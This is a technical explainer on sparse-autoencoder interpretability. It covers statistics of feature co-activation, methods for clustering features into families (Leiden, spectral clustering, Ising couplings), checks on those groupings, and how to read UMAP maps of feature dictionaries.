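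Longer windows also raise the overlap expected by chance. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, scattered at random, fires in 92% of 256-token blocks, and one that fires on 2% fires in over 99%. The unrelated pair in the table would therefore have a Jaccard similarity of 0.92 by block, up from 0.007 by token, though its phi would still be zero. The effect is smaller for real features because they fire in bursts, but a Jaccard score by block still needs to be compared with chance.

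Independence also depends on the corpus. Suppose the 10,000 tokens were all French, and two features for French text fired together twice, the number expected if they were independent. Now add 90,000 English tokens on which neither fires. The expected number of joint firings falls to 0.2, so the two observed are now ten times the expected number. Mixing the languages has created an association without any change in the features. Jaccard stays at 0.007, because it excludes tokens on which neither feature fires, while phi rises from 0 to 0.013.

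Suvorikova and colleagues measured a corpus effect. They trained five SAEs on the same small language model, with different random starting values, and scored how much the SAEs' features disagreed in their activations. With the weights fixed, the disagreement was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. About 36% of the difference came from changes in activation similarity, and the rest came from changes in how much each feature contributed.

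### Rare features

Most pairs of features in a large dictionary rarely fire together, so a few coincidences can look like a relation. For one pair of neighbouring layers, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* reports that at least 96% of feature pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens, and 86% still did in 10 million. It also notes that correlations based on fewer than about ten joint firings may be spurious.

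If two features each fire 100 times in 10 million tokens, we would expect 0.001 joint firings by chance. A single joint firing gives a phi of about 0.01, twenty times the size of the median Levinson measured, and that firing might come from one odd document.

More text improves the correlation estimates, but it is easy to conclude too early that a sample is large enough. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* compared 10 million tokens with 100 million and found that correlations changed by only 0.00019 on average. That average covers all pairs with a defined correlation, and most of those are near zero in both samples, so it is weak evidence that the correlations of rare pairs had stabilized.

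The number of tokens also overstates the evidence, because tokens from the same document are not independent. A single page that repeats one phrase 40 times could supply half of the 80 joint firings in the worked example. The standard error of about 9 for that count, which puts phi between roughly 0.50 and 0.62, assumes independent tokens. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore resample whole documents to get confidence intervals for their comparisons. In a synthetic test, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.5–95.5% of cases. Coverage fell well below 95% when rare documents had a large effect on the estimates. For rare features, it therefore helps to count how many different documents contain a joint firing.

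### Close directions without joint firing, and the reverse

Decoder similarity does not determine co-activation, even with unlimited text. Suvorikova and colleagues need only one example in each direction to prove that the two don't constrain each other.

For the first, let every activation vector be $x = z\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed unit vector and $z$ is a positive strength that varies between tokens. Two features share the decoder direction $g$. One fires with activation $z$ when $z \le 2$, and the other does so when $z > 2$. Exactly one of them contributes $z\,g$ on every token, so the reconstruction is perfect. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.

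For the second, let $x = z\,(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. One feature adds $z\,g_1$ and the other adds $z\,g_2$. The reconstruction is again perfect, but the decoder similarity is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

These examples show what is possible, but not what training is likely to produce. The first allows the encoder to be any function of the input, but a standard SAE encoder applies a ReLU to a quantity that changes linearly with $z$, so a feature that fires more strongly as $z$ grows cannot switch off once $z$ passes 2. A real SAE would need some other cue in the activation vector to tell the two cases apart.

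A standard encoder can produce perpendicular features that always fire together, as in the second example, but training with an L1 penalty discourages this because a single combined feature would give the same reconstruction at a lower penalty, as with the blue square. Parallel features that never fire together add no extra penalty, so training doesn't discourage them. Decoder similarity and co-activation are related in practice (Li and colleagues found higher phi between features with closer directions), but a search that uses only one of them can miss relations that the other would find.

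### Clusters of co-firing features in two language models

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied whether features can be understood individually or only together with the features they fire alongside. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 small, in seven sizes from 768 to 49,152 features at one layer, and Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They counted how often features fired on the same token, with a default activation threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 small.

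They first compared how often each pair of features fired together with the product of the two features' separate firing rates, which is the rate expected if the features fired independently. The observed rates were more spread out than the predicted ones. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected by chance, and a smaller number fired together more often than expected.

To find groups, the researchers converted the counts to Jaccard similarities, because a few features fire on very many tokens and would otherwise be linked to almost everything. They treated the features as points in a network and used the similarity between two features as the strength of their link. Nearly every feature had many weak links, so they removed links below a cut-off, which they set so that the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Most features were then isolated, and the rest formed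 clusters.

In Gemma 2 2B, the beginning-of-text token activated so many features at once that the search produced a very high cut-off, so Clarke and colleagues excluded special tokens from that model's counts.

To examine a cluster, they collected tokens that activate its features and recorded the features' activations on each token. They then plotted these activations using principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which data vary most.

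**Composition** means that features combine, each supplying part of a description. A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature, the hub, is active in all of these phrases. Three others fire for "some of", for "all of", and for "one of" followed by a number, as in "one of five members". Their combinations have predictable meanings. When the "some of" and "all of" features fire together, the phrase usually describes an amount in between. It tends to be "many of" if the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of" if the "all of" feature is stronger. The "one of" and "all of" features fire together on phrases like "each of".

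The hub of another cluster shows how a feature can be misread when examined alone. Layer 0 of GPT-2 small has one feature for each day of the week and an eighth linked to all seven. By itself, the eighth looks like a second feature for Tuesday, but it fires together with any day's feature when the token has no space in front of it ("Friday" and " Friday" are different tokens). Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British and American spelling and for words ending in "-ist" and "-ism".

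A third, less certain case is a group of five features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small that fire inside the random-looking strings at the end of shortened social media links. Four of them fire on different stretches of the string, so together they might encode a character's position in it. The researchers did not test how accurately that position could be recovered.

The other interpretation is **ambiguity**, where features stand for alternative meanings and fire together when the text leaves the meaning open. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a cluster separates uses of "how", with one feature for questions ("How did you guys meet?") and another for degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Phrases such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, split the activation between the features. A cluster in Gemma 2 2B similarly separates possessives by type of owner, with separate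 features for objects, for particular people or groups, and for generic people such as "the sellers". As examples move from one type of owner to another, one feature weakens steadily while the other strengthens.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that joint firing of this kind could measure the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning. The evidence doesn't yet rule out a simpler explanation. If the model represents these uses along a continuum, an SAE with features only at the ends has to reconstruct the middle by combining those features, whether or not the model is uncertain about the meaning. The same applies to "some of" and "all of", so the activations alone don't distinguish composition from ambiguity. Changing the features and observing the effect on the model's output could help, but the study doesn't include such tests.

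The researchers also selected their examples, looking through plots for interpretable cases. For Gemma 2 2B, they searched clusters of five to seven features. They report that clusters in that model were generally harder to interpret, and that the most active features on a cluster's tokens often lay outside the cluster. They conclude that most features can be understood separately, even within clusters.

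Co-firing counts can miss features that are clearly related. A cluster in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction in activation space, to recognise the number words from "one" to "ten". The feature closest to the probe's direction fires most strongly on "one", but it almost never fires together with the other number features, so a better clustering of the same counts would not have recovered it. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may be due to feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over a general feature's role in some cases and the general feature does not fire. Similarly, the GPT-2 small dictionary has a feature for May, but it is isolated from the cluster of months.

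Both the rate of joint firing and the size of clusters fell as dictionaries grew. Part of the fall in the rate occurs because larger dictionaries have more possible pairs. In GPT-2 small, the number of active features per token levels off at about 30, which makes 435 active pairs. Doubling a dictionary from 24,576 to 49,152 features quadruples the number of possible pairs, so the average pair fires together a quarter as often even if nothing else changes. The comparison with chance is more informative, and pairs that fire together more often than chance also became less common in larger dictionaries. The trend in cluster size is harder to interpret because the cut-off for links depends on the SAE, and a stricter cut-off alone produces smaller clusters.

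In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) says the decline is probably caused by feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. In the coloured-shapes example, the larger dictionary needs only one active feature where the smaller one combines two. If splitting is the cause, some composition in small dictionaries comes from their size and may not reflect how the language model represents things. The number of active features also matters. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, SAEs averaging 22 and 80 active features per token had similar clusters for amounts, but the categories were more distinct and mixed less in the SAE with 22. Clusters caused by ambiguity could instead grow with the dictionary, as more possible meanings get their own features, but Clarke and colleagues did not test this.

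## Grouping features into families

A pairwise score measures how closely two features are related, but a concept such as Arabic script is often represented by many features. A feature family is a group of features in one dictionary that are variants or parts of one broader concept. Most methods for finding families treat the features as points in a graph and the pairwise scores as the weights of the links between them. They remove weak links, then group features that have strong links to one another.

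### How the pruning threshold changes the groups

Suppose that six features fire on mentions of cats, dogs, pets, vets, surgeons and hospitals, and that we score each pair by Jaccard similarity over passages of text. Cat–dog and surgeon–hospital score 0.5. Pet scores 0.4 with both cat and dog, vet scores 0.3 with both surgeon and hospital, and pet–vet scores 0.2. All other pairs score zero. The simplest rule puts two features in the same group if any chain of remaining links connects them:

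| Links kept | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0.10 and above | {cat, dog, pet, vet, surgeon, hospital} |
| 0.25 and above | {cat, dog, pet}, {vet, surgeon, hospital} |
| 0.35 and above | {cat, dog, pet}, {surgeon, hospital}, {vet} |
| 0.45 and above | {cat, dog}, {surgeon, hospital}, {pet}, {vet} |

At the lowest threshold, one weak link between pet and vet merges animals with medicine. At the highest, pet is on its own, even though it is the most general animal feature. Clarke and colleagues used this chain rule, so they had to limit the size of the largest group. The more elaborate procedures depend less on any single link, but they all have settings that play a similar role to the threshold.

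### Parents and children

O'Neill and colleagues introduced feature families in 2024, for SAEs trained on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Each abstract has a single embedding vector, so two features co-activate if they fire on the same abstract. They trained separate SAEs on 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts.

The procedure begins by discarding features whose descriptions are unreliable. One language model describes each feature from abstracts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict whether the feature fires on other abstracts. Only features whose predictions score at least 0.8 on two accuracy measures remain. For each remaining pair, the procedure counts the abstracts $C_{ij}$ on which both features fire, and divides by the number $f_i$ on which feature $i$ fires:

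$$C^{\text{norm}}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i}$$

If a feature for galaxies fires on 5,000 abstracts and one for dwarf galaxies fires on 200, with 180 in common, the score is 0.9 from the narrow feature to the broad one and 0.036 in the other direction. The procedure removes scores below 0.1.

The procedure then builds a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. Each link becomes an arrow from the feature that fires more often to the one that fires less often, on the assumption that the more frequent feature is more general. A feature with no arrow pointing to it is a parent, and its family is every feature that can be reached from it by following the arrows. The procedure then removes the parents, rebuilds the tree and searches again, for three rounds in all, which reveals smaller families inside the larger ones.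 If two families share more than 60% of their combined members, it keeps only one.

In the six-feature graph, suppose that pet and hospital fire most often, vet fires least often, and cat fires more often than dog. With Jaccard scores as weights and ties broken in favour of cat and hospital, the arrows run from pet to cat and vet, from cat to dog, and from hospital to surgeon and vet. Vet therefore belongs to both families, which suits its meaning but is not allowed under the chain rule. Removing the two parents leaves the pairs cat–dog and surgeon–vet. The procedure discards surgeon–vet as a duplicate because it makes up two thirds of the hospital family. The tree also loses information by dropping the pet–dog link, which scores 0.4. It keeps the pet–vet link, which scores only 0.2, because nothing else connects the two halves.

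In the dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues examined most closely, the median family had five to seven members. One astrophysics family covers machine-learning methods, including neural networks, Gaussian processes and regression. If families are hierarchies, child features should fire with their parent feature more than with each other. In astrophysics they did, by a median factor of about 7 to 12, depending on the dictionary. In machine learning the factor was only 1.2 to 3.5, so some of those families look more like groups of features at the same level.

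The team also found that co-activation was 1.8 to 8.4 times as high inside families as between them, with the lowest ratios in the largest dictionaries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team used the same co-activation counts to choose the families. Co-activation would be somewhat higher inside them even if the features fired at random.

### Leiden community detection

*Anatomy of Post-Training* groups features to predict what a language model will learn from preference data (pairs of responses with one marked as better). The study tests groups because a large SAE may split a behaviour, such as refusing a request, among many narrow features.

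The study's SAE has 65,536 features and was trained on a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The study records whether each feature fires anywhere in a sample of text, computes normalised mutual information for every pair of features, and keeps the top 1% of pairs as weighted links. The 2.1 billion pairs yield about 21 million links, an average of 655 per feature. The chain rule would probably put nearly all the features in such a dense graph into one group.

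The study instead uses the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups that have more link weight inside them than we would expect from how strongly their members connect to the graph as a whole. A common measure of this is modularity:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{S_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

$W$ is the total weight of all links, and $W_c$ is the weight of links inside group $c$. $S_c$ is the sum of its members' link weights, so links inside the group count twice. With all seven links kept, the six-feature graph has a modularity of 0.42 if we separate animals from medicine. Moving vet to the animals lowers it to 0.20, and putting all six features in one group gives zero. Modularity therefore separates the two topics without any pruning.

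Leiden starts with every feature in its own group and moves features one at a time into neighbouring groups when this raises the score. It then separates poorly connected parts within each group, treats each resulting group as a single point, and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The older Louvain algorithm omits the separation step, so it can return groups whose parts have no links between them.

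*Anatomy of Post-Training* discards groups with fewer than four features, which leaves 814 groups. One of these groups fires on discussions of Judaism and Christianity, including scripture and worship.

In large graphs, maximizing modularity can merge weakly linked groups. Merging groups $a$ and $b$ raises modularity whenever the link weight between them exceeds $S_aS_b/2W$. For animals and medicine this threshold is 2.8 × 2.4 / 5.2 = 1.29, far above the pet–vet link of 0.2. If the same six features, with the same links, were part of a graph with a total weight of 100, the threshold would fall to 0.03 and the two groups would merge. Many implementations therefore have a resolution setting that multiplies the second term of the formula, and higher values give smaller groups.

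This may explain some odd groups. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* ran Louvain and Leiden on features from all layers of GPT-2 small, using several scores as link weights. Jaccard similarity gave a group of 11 features for the C++ programming language, and the one-way sufficiency score gave a group of 14 for various operations. But a group of 24 based on Pearson correlation combines two unrelated names, "Allen" and "Adams". Alternatively, the names might appear in similar texts, in which case the correlation would be real but the group would still not be a family.

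*Anatomy of Post-Training* also groups features without a graph. It represents each feature by its activations on 30,000 sampled examples, compresses these to 128 numbers, and runs k-means, which divides the features into a chosen number of clusters around central points. One version uses activations on the prompts. Another uses the difference in activations between the better and worse responses, so each cluster contains features that change together when a response improves. K-means assigns every feature to a cluster, whereas the Leiden procedure leaves some features ungrouped.

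### Spectral clustering on decoder similarity

Graph methods also work with decoder directions, using cosines as link weights and setting negative ones to zero. Spectral clustering is a common choice. It divides each row of the link-weight matrix by its sum to get a matrix $P$, whose entries are the probabilities that a random walk moves from one feature to another. The walk tends to stay inside a strongly linked group for a long time, and the eigenvectors of $P$ with the largest eigenvalues identify these groups. To find $K$ groups, the algorithm gives each feature $K$ coordinates, one from each of the top $K$ eigenvectors, and runs k-means on these coordinates.

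The first eigenvector is the same for every feature and separates nothing. In the six-feature graph, the second has an eigenvalue of 0.88 and these entries, up to an arbitrary scale:

| Cat | Dog | Pet | Vet | Surgeon | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.37 | −1.37 | −1.00 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |

Dividing the features at zero gives an animal group and a medicine group, with pet and vet nearest the boundary. The researcher has to choose $K$, and a poor choice will split real families or merge them. Li and colleagues instead used spectral clustering on co-activation to find the larger "lobes" that they compared with decoder geometry. Another approach is to draw a map of the dictionary and then run HDBSCAN on it to find dense regions.

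### Families in the firing records but no blocks in the decoder

O'Neill and colleagues also looked for families in the decoder matrix. If features form separate groups, reordering the matrix should collect its large entries into blocks. Gao and colleagues had found two such groups by reordering the singular vectors with a one-dimensional UMAP, so O'Neill and colleagues repeated that method. They also tried a second reordering algorithm on both the singular vectors and the matrix itself. Neither method produced meaningful blocks. They don't explain why, though several explanations are plausible.

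Blocks in the decoder matrix may have been the wrong structure to search for. A block means that some features use entries of the embedding vector that other features hardly use, and features can have close directions without this. Rotating the whole space would keep every cosine the same but remove any blocks. The singular vectors were also used without their singular values, so a component that accounts for very little of the decoder counts as much as one that accounts for a lot.

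The measure that reveals a family may also depend on how the SAE splits a topic into features. Suppose that abstracts on subtopic $i$ have the vector $g + u_i$, where $g$ is common to the whole topic and $u_i$ is specific to the subtopic, and that $g$ and all the $u_i$ are perpendicular and equally long. An SAE could learn $g$ as a parent and each $u_i$ as a child. Every child would then fire with the parent and never with another child, and all the decoder directions would be perpendicular. It could instead learn one feature per subtopic with the direction $(g + u_i)/\sqrt{2}$. Like "blue square" and "blue circle", these features would have pairwise cosines of 0.5 but would never fire together. The topic would therefore form a family by co-activation in the first dictionary and by decoder similarity in the second. The procedure of O'Neill and colleagues can find only the first kind of family.

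The two searches also covered different features, because families include only features with reliable descriptions. Families can overlap, so no ordering could put each one in a separate block. A fairer test would compare the average cosine similarity within each family with that of random groups of the same size. The result also doesn't generalise to all dictionaries, since Bricken and colleagues found close Arabic and base64 features.

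### Groups that encode one quantity

The members of a family may also represent different values of one quantity. A language model could represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. No single direction can describe a circle, so an SAE has to use several features, none of which represents the whole quantity.

Engels, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched for such groups in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. They clustered features by decoder similarity, rebuilt the activation vectors from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes of variation. In GPT-2 small, the clusters for days and months formed circles. Any group of features produces some plot, so they also tested whether the points could be split into independent coordinates or into separate features that rarely occur together. A circle cannot be split in either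 way. They also changed the position on the circle inside two larger models as these answered questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and the answers changed accordingly. That experiment tested circles in the models' activations, so it is stronger evidence that the circular quantity exists than that the clustering chose the right SAE features.

O'Neill and colleagues used the same projection on three of their families and found no circles or other curved shapes. Many points lay along straight lines, one line for each feature, because those abstracts activated only one feature in the family. These families appear to be collections of separate topics, so features in the same family do not necessarily encode positions along a shared quantity.

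Clustering by decoder similarity can also fail to group features that represent different values of the same quantity. If the decoder directions for the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, but days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. Spectral clustering can still group all seven by linking distant days through the days in between, but a rule that requires every pair to be close cannot.

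Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied more of these shapes, which they call manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that activations for temperatures and ages lay along curves, those for days formed a circle, and those for years formed a helix. When they moved an activation gradually along one of these shapes, the model's next-word probabilities also shifted smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "hot".

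The team then trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of this model and tested how many features it took to rebuild each shape. Accuracy kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs spread each quantity over many partly redundant features, so it is unclear exactly which features belong to the group. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

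Bhalla and colleagues also cite Karkada and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that these shapes reflect uncertainty over the values a concept can take. So if features for Wednesday and Thursday both fire, the model may be representing either an intermediate time or uncertainty about which day applies. Clarke and colleagues similarly found it hard to tell composition from ambiguity.

### Finding groups with an Ising model

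Features for different values of one quantity may never fire together, which phi and similar scores hardly register when the features are sparse. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use the Ising model, originally a model of magnets, which can represent both joint firing and mutual exclusion. Let $s_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and −1 if it does not. The model gives each firing pattern the probability

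$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Each $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two features tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. For a dictionary of only two features, the formula gives

$$J = \frac{1}{4}\ln\frac{n_{11}n_{00}}{n_{10}n_{01}}$$

where the counts are those of the two-by-two table for co-activation. With the table's original numbers, in which the features fire together 80 times, the coupling is 1.45. As the number of joint firings approaches zero, the coupling falls without limit.

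In a larger dictionary, each coupling describes the relation between two features when all the others are held fixed. Suppose a topic feature fires on 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, and two narrower features each fire on 200 of those 1,000, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. The narrower features fire together on about 40 tokens, compared with the 4 expected from their overall rates, so most co-activation scores would link them. But once we know whether the topic feature fires, knowing whether one narrower feature fires doesn't help us predict the other, so their coupling is zero. The Ising model therefore removes indirect links, but not every link that comes from the corpus. Two unrelated concepts that often appear together would still have a positive coupling if no other feature accounted for their co-occurrence.

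Because an exact fit would require summing over every possible firing pattern, Bhalla and colleagues instead fit a model that predicts each feature from all the others, penalizing couplings that the data don't support. They then ignore the signs of the couplings and run Louvain on their sizes, so features that exclude each other can belong to the same group. Finally, they check whether a few axes account for most of the variation in each group's activations, as they should if the group encodes a simple quantity.

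The first test used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes active at a time and an SAE with 512 features. The couplings formed clear blocks that matched the shapes when roughly 8 to 16 features were active per input, but the blocks were weaker below that range and broke up above it. This was a favourable test because the experimenters sampled the active shapes independently of one another, whereas concepts in real text occur together for many reasons.

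For the language model, the researchers compared five scores on the three features most relevant to each of colours, days and temperatures. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires given that another does) separated the three groups most clearly. Decoder similarity and Pearson correlation did not recover them. The comparison covers nine features, which form nine pairs within groups and 27 between them, so it is weak evidence about decoder similarity in general. It also gives no clear reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which takes much less compute.

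Applied to an SAE with 32,768 features, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without taking these concepts as input. It also found a group that nobody had specified in advance, for the degree of uncertainty or measurement error in scientific text. Still, Bhalla and colleagues consider this kind of recovery unreliable, partly because some features respond to more than one thing. Rare features are also a problem. If two independent features fire on 200 and 100 of 10,000 tokens, there is about a 14% chance that they never fire together, so a lack of joint firings is poor evidence that the two exclude each other.

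### Checking a grouping

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data have none, so one check is to change the settings slightly and see whether the groups stay similar. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) uses a procedure for choosing a pruning threshold that is useful here, although its graph links descriptions of social situations, not SAE features. It removes the weakest links in steps of 10%, runs Louvain after each step, and compares successive groupings with the adjusted Rand index. This index is 1 if two groupings agree about every pair of items and averages zero if they agree only by chance. The groupings changed least with 30% of links removed for full texts and 40% for titles.

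In the six-feature graph, the index is 0 when the threshold moves from 0.10 to 0.25, 0.71 from 0.25 to 0.35, and 0.59 from 0.35 to 0.45. The grouping is most stable between 0.25 and 0.35, which supports one group of animal features and one of medical features, though it is uncertain where vet belongs. But stability can be trivial, because once pruning has isolated every feature, further pruning changes nothing and the index is 1.

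The same index can compare groups found in two halves of a corpus, which should not share documents, or in repeated runs of Leiden, whose result can depend on the order in which it visits features. *Anatomy of Post-Training* also uses a split-half check, but it keeps the feature groups fixed and tests whether the difference between better and worse responses has the same sign in both halves of the preference data. This tests the conclusions drawn from the groups, not whether the groups would reappear.

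Groups of features may be more reproducible than the individual features in them. Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs trained on the same layer and found that individual decoder directions matched only weakly, but the SAEs' activations agreed strongly on inputs that varied a single quantity. Different dictionaries can apparently divide the same circle or curve in different places.

A second check is to compare the result with shuffled data. *A Blue Start* (2025) does this for a social network built from "starter packs", which are lists of recommended accounts. Leiden found 503 communities. The study then scored how widely each pack's accounts were spread across communities, from 0 (a single community) to 1 (the widest possible spread). The average was 0.16, compared with 0.576 in a random network that kept each account's number of links but rewired them. The communities therefore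 reflect more than the popularity of some accounts.

A good randomized baseline for co-activation between SAE features is to shift each feature's whole firing record by a different random amount. This preserves how often the feature fires and its tendency to fire in bursts, but removes any real relation to other features. The researcher then has to repeat the whole procedure on the shifted records. A rule that keeps the top 1% of pairs will produce as many links as before, and Leiden will find groups in them, so the number of groups is not informative. Link strength and modularity should be clearly higher in the real data. For decoder similarity, the baseline is random directions.

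Neither check shows that a group has a meaning. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model describe each family from its members' descriptions, then predict which abstracts would activate the family. Median correlations between prediction and activation ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 across the dictionaries. Only 23–41% of features belonged to a family that passed the 0.8 threshold on both measures, and the lowest-scoring families seemed mostly spurious. Families with a clearer parent-and-child structure were only slightly easier to interpret (rank correlation of 0.22).

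A broad description can also make prediction too easy. "Machine learning" would fit many random sets of features from a dictionary trained on machine-learning papers, so an evaluation should compare the scores with those of random groups of the same size. A stricter test would replace one member of a family with a feature from a neighbouring family and ask a person or a language model to find the intruder.

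O'Neill and colleagues also tested families by turning all of a family's features up or down in a search query. A language model given the new search results identified the change about as accurately as it did for single features. Turning families down worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but turning them up did not. The researchers suggest that removing a general concept requires suppressing all its narrower versions, while adding one does not require activating them all.

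## Two-dimensional maps of a dictionary

Clustering returns lists of features, and reading hundreds of lists is slow. A two-dimensional map shows the whole dictionary at once, with each feature as a point and related features close together. But a decoder direction for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, so the map can't preserve most of the angles between features. Most maps of SAE dictionaries use UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), an algorithm that prioritises keeping each feature close to its nearest neighbours.

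### How UMAP places the features

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) justify UMAP with topology, but the computation only involves a graph. UMAP links each feature to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the linked features in the plane.

To build the graph, UMAP finds the $k$ features at the smallest cosine distance, $d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$, from each feature. The researcher chooses $k$, and 15 is a common value. Each link from feature $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1:

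$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij} - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from feature $i$ to its nearest neighbour. UMAP sets the scale $\sigma_i$ separately for each feature, so that the weights of its $k$ links add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 4$ they add up to 2, as for these two features:

| Feature | Cosines with its four neighbours | Link weights |
|---|---|---|
| In a close family | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
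| Isolated | 0.080, 0.077, 0.074, 0.071 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

The isolated feature's cosines are roughly what we would expect by chance among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions. UMAP still gives it the same weights as the family member, because it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour from each distance and rescales what remains. This keeps every feature connected to at least one other, but discards how close its neighbours are.

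The link between two features can have a different weight in each direction, because each feature has its own distance scale. UMAP combines the two weights as $w_{ij} + w_{ji} - w_{ij}w_{ji}$, so weights of 0.54 and 0.30 become 0.68.

The layout usually starts from eigenvectors of the graph, much as in spectral clustering. UMAP then moves the points. It treats two points at distance $r$ in the plane as having a link of strength

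$$q = \frac{1}{1 + a\,r^{2b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. The aim is to reduce the total mismatch between these strengths and the combined weights $w$:

$$C = \sum_{i<j}\left[w\ln\frac{w}{q} + (1-w)\ln\frac{1-w}{1-q}\right]$$

The first term pulls linked features together and the second pushes unlinked features apart. Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so UMAP samples pairs at random. Two runs on the same dictionary therefore give different maps.

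t-SNE, an older method, also tries to preserve neighbourhoods. It converts the distances from each feature into probabilities that fall off along a Gaussian curve, whose width adapts to the local density, and looks for positions in the plane that give similar probabilities. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP keeps more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE, but they base this on looking at maps of a few datasets.

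A map can also use the top two axes from principal component analysis (PCA), which have a definite meaning, unlike the axes of a UMAP or t-SNE map. But if directions in 2,304 dimensions are spread evenly, two axes account for only about 0.09% of their variance. PCA is therefore more useful for a small group, such as the weekday features, than for a whole dictionary.

### The maps of 2023 and 2024

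Bricken and colleagues made UMAP familiar in this field with an interactive map of two dictionaries, one of 512 features and one of 4,096. Both dictionaries describe the same layer, so their feature directions lie in the same space and a single UMAP run could place all 4,608 points. Another map added a dictionary of 16,384 features. The team wanted to see how features split as a dictionary grows. Features for base64, Arabic script and many other specific contexts formed clusters on the map.

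Bricken and colleagues took this as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their directions. The clusters are good evidence that these features are among each other's nearest neighbours. But UMAP can place a neighbour with a cosine of 0.08 as close as one with a cosine of 0.60, so the cosines are needed to show that the angles are small.

Templeton and colleagues also published an interactive UMAP for Claude 3 Sonnet, but examined three neighbourhoods in more detail. For each, they chose a central feature and collected the features closest to it by cosine similarity across their three dictionaries. They found features for San Francisco landmarks near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

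The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had several distinct clusters. One covered weakened immune systems, and others covered particular diseases, immune responses, and techniques such as vaccination. A cluster for immunity in the legal and social sense was well apart from these. The features around an inner conflict feature did not form clean clusters, but different regions still had different themes. Features for balancing trade-offs were near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and far from those for guilt and emotional struggle.

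Templeton and colleagues concluded that distance in decoder space corresponds roughly to how related two concepts are. Their examples support this more for cosine similarity, which they used to select the features, than for distance on a map. The examples also cover only three neighbourhoods, which the researchers chose and interpreted by eye. Legal immunity may be in the immunology neighbourhood because of the shared word, since the two topics have little else in common.

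Other dictionaries have produced maps with no visible structure. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies SAEs trained on two models of gene activity in single cells. UMAP gave shapeless clouds, which the paper attributes to the directions being almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0007 over all pairs. This average does not rule out families of similar features. A dictionary with 1,000 families of ten features, with cosines of 0.6 within families and 0 between them, would have an average of only 0.0005. The cosines between nearest neighbours would be more informative.

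The paper instead shows a graph of features that fire together, with links drawn only within the modules already found. This is a reasonable way to display the modules, but it cannot confirm them because it omits every link between modules.

### Reading a map

Short distances are the most reliable part of a UMAP map, because separating two strongly linked features raises the mismatch a lot, but two dimensions are too few to show every neighbourhood correctly. In a plane, at most five points can all be closer to a central point than to one another. If a dictionary has a general feature with twenty narrower versions, each with a cosine of 0.5 with the general feature and 0.25 with the others, any flat map must put some of the narrower features closer to each other than to the general one.

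Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example from Gemma 2 2B in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. Two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space, but UMAP distorts their closeness. Points close together on a map are therefore candidates for related features, and their cosines are easy to check.

Distances between clusters are much less informative. If neither feature in a pair is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours, their link has weight zero, whether their cosine is 0.2 or −0.2. The push between unlinked points also fades quickly with distance. With $a = b = 1$, moving an unlinked pair from 0.5 to 1 unit apart lowers its mismatch by 0.92, but moving it from 5 to 10 units apart lowers it by only 0.03. The distance between two remote clusters therefore depends heavily on where they started and on their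 links to other clusters.

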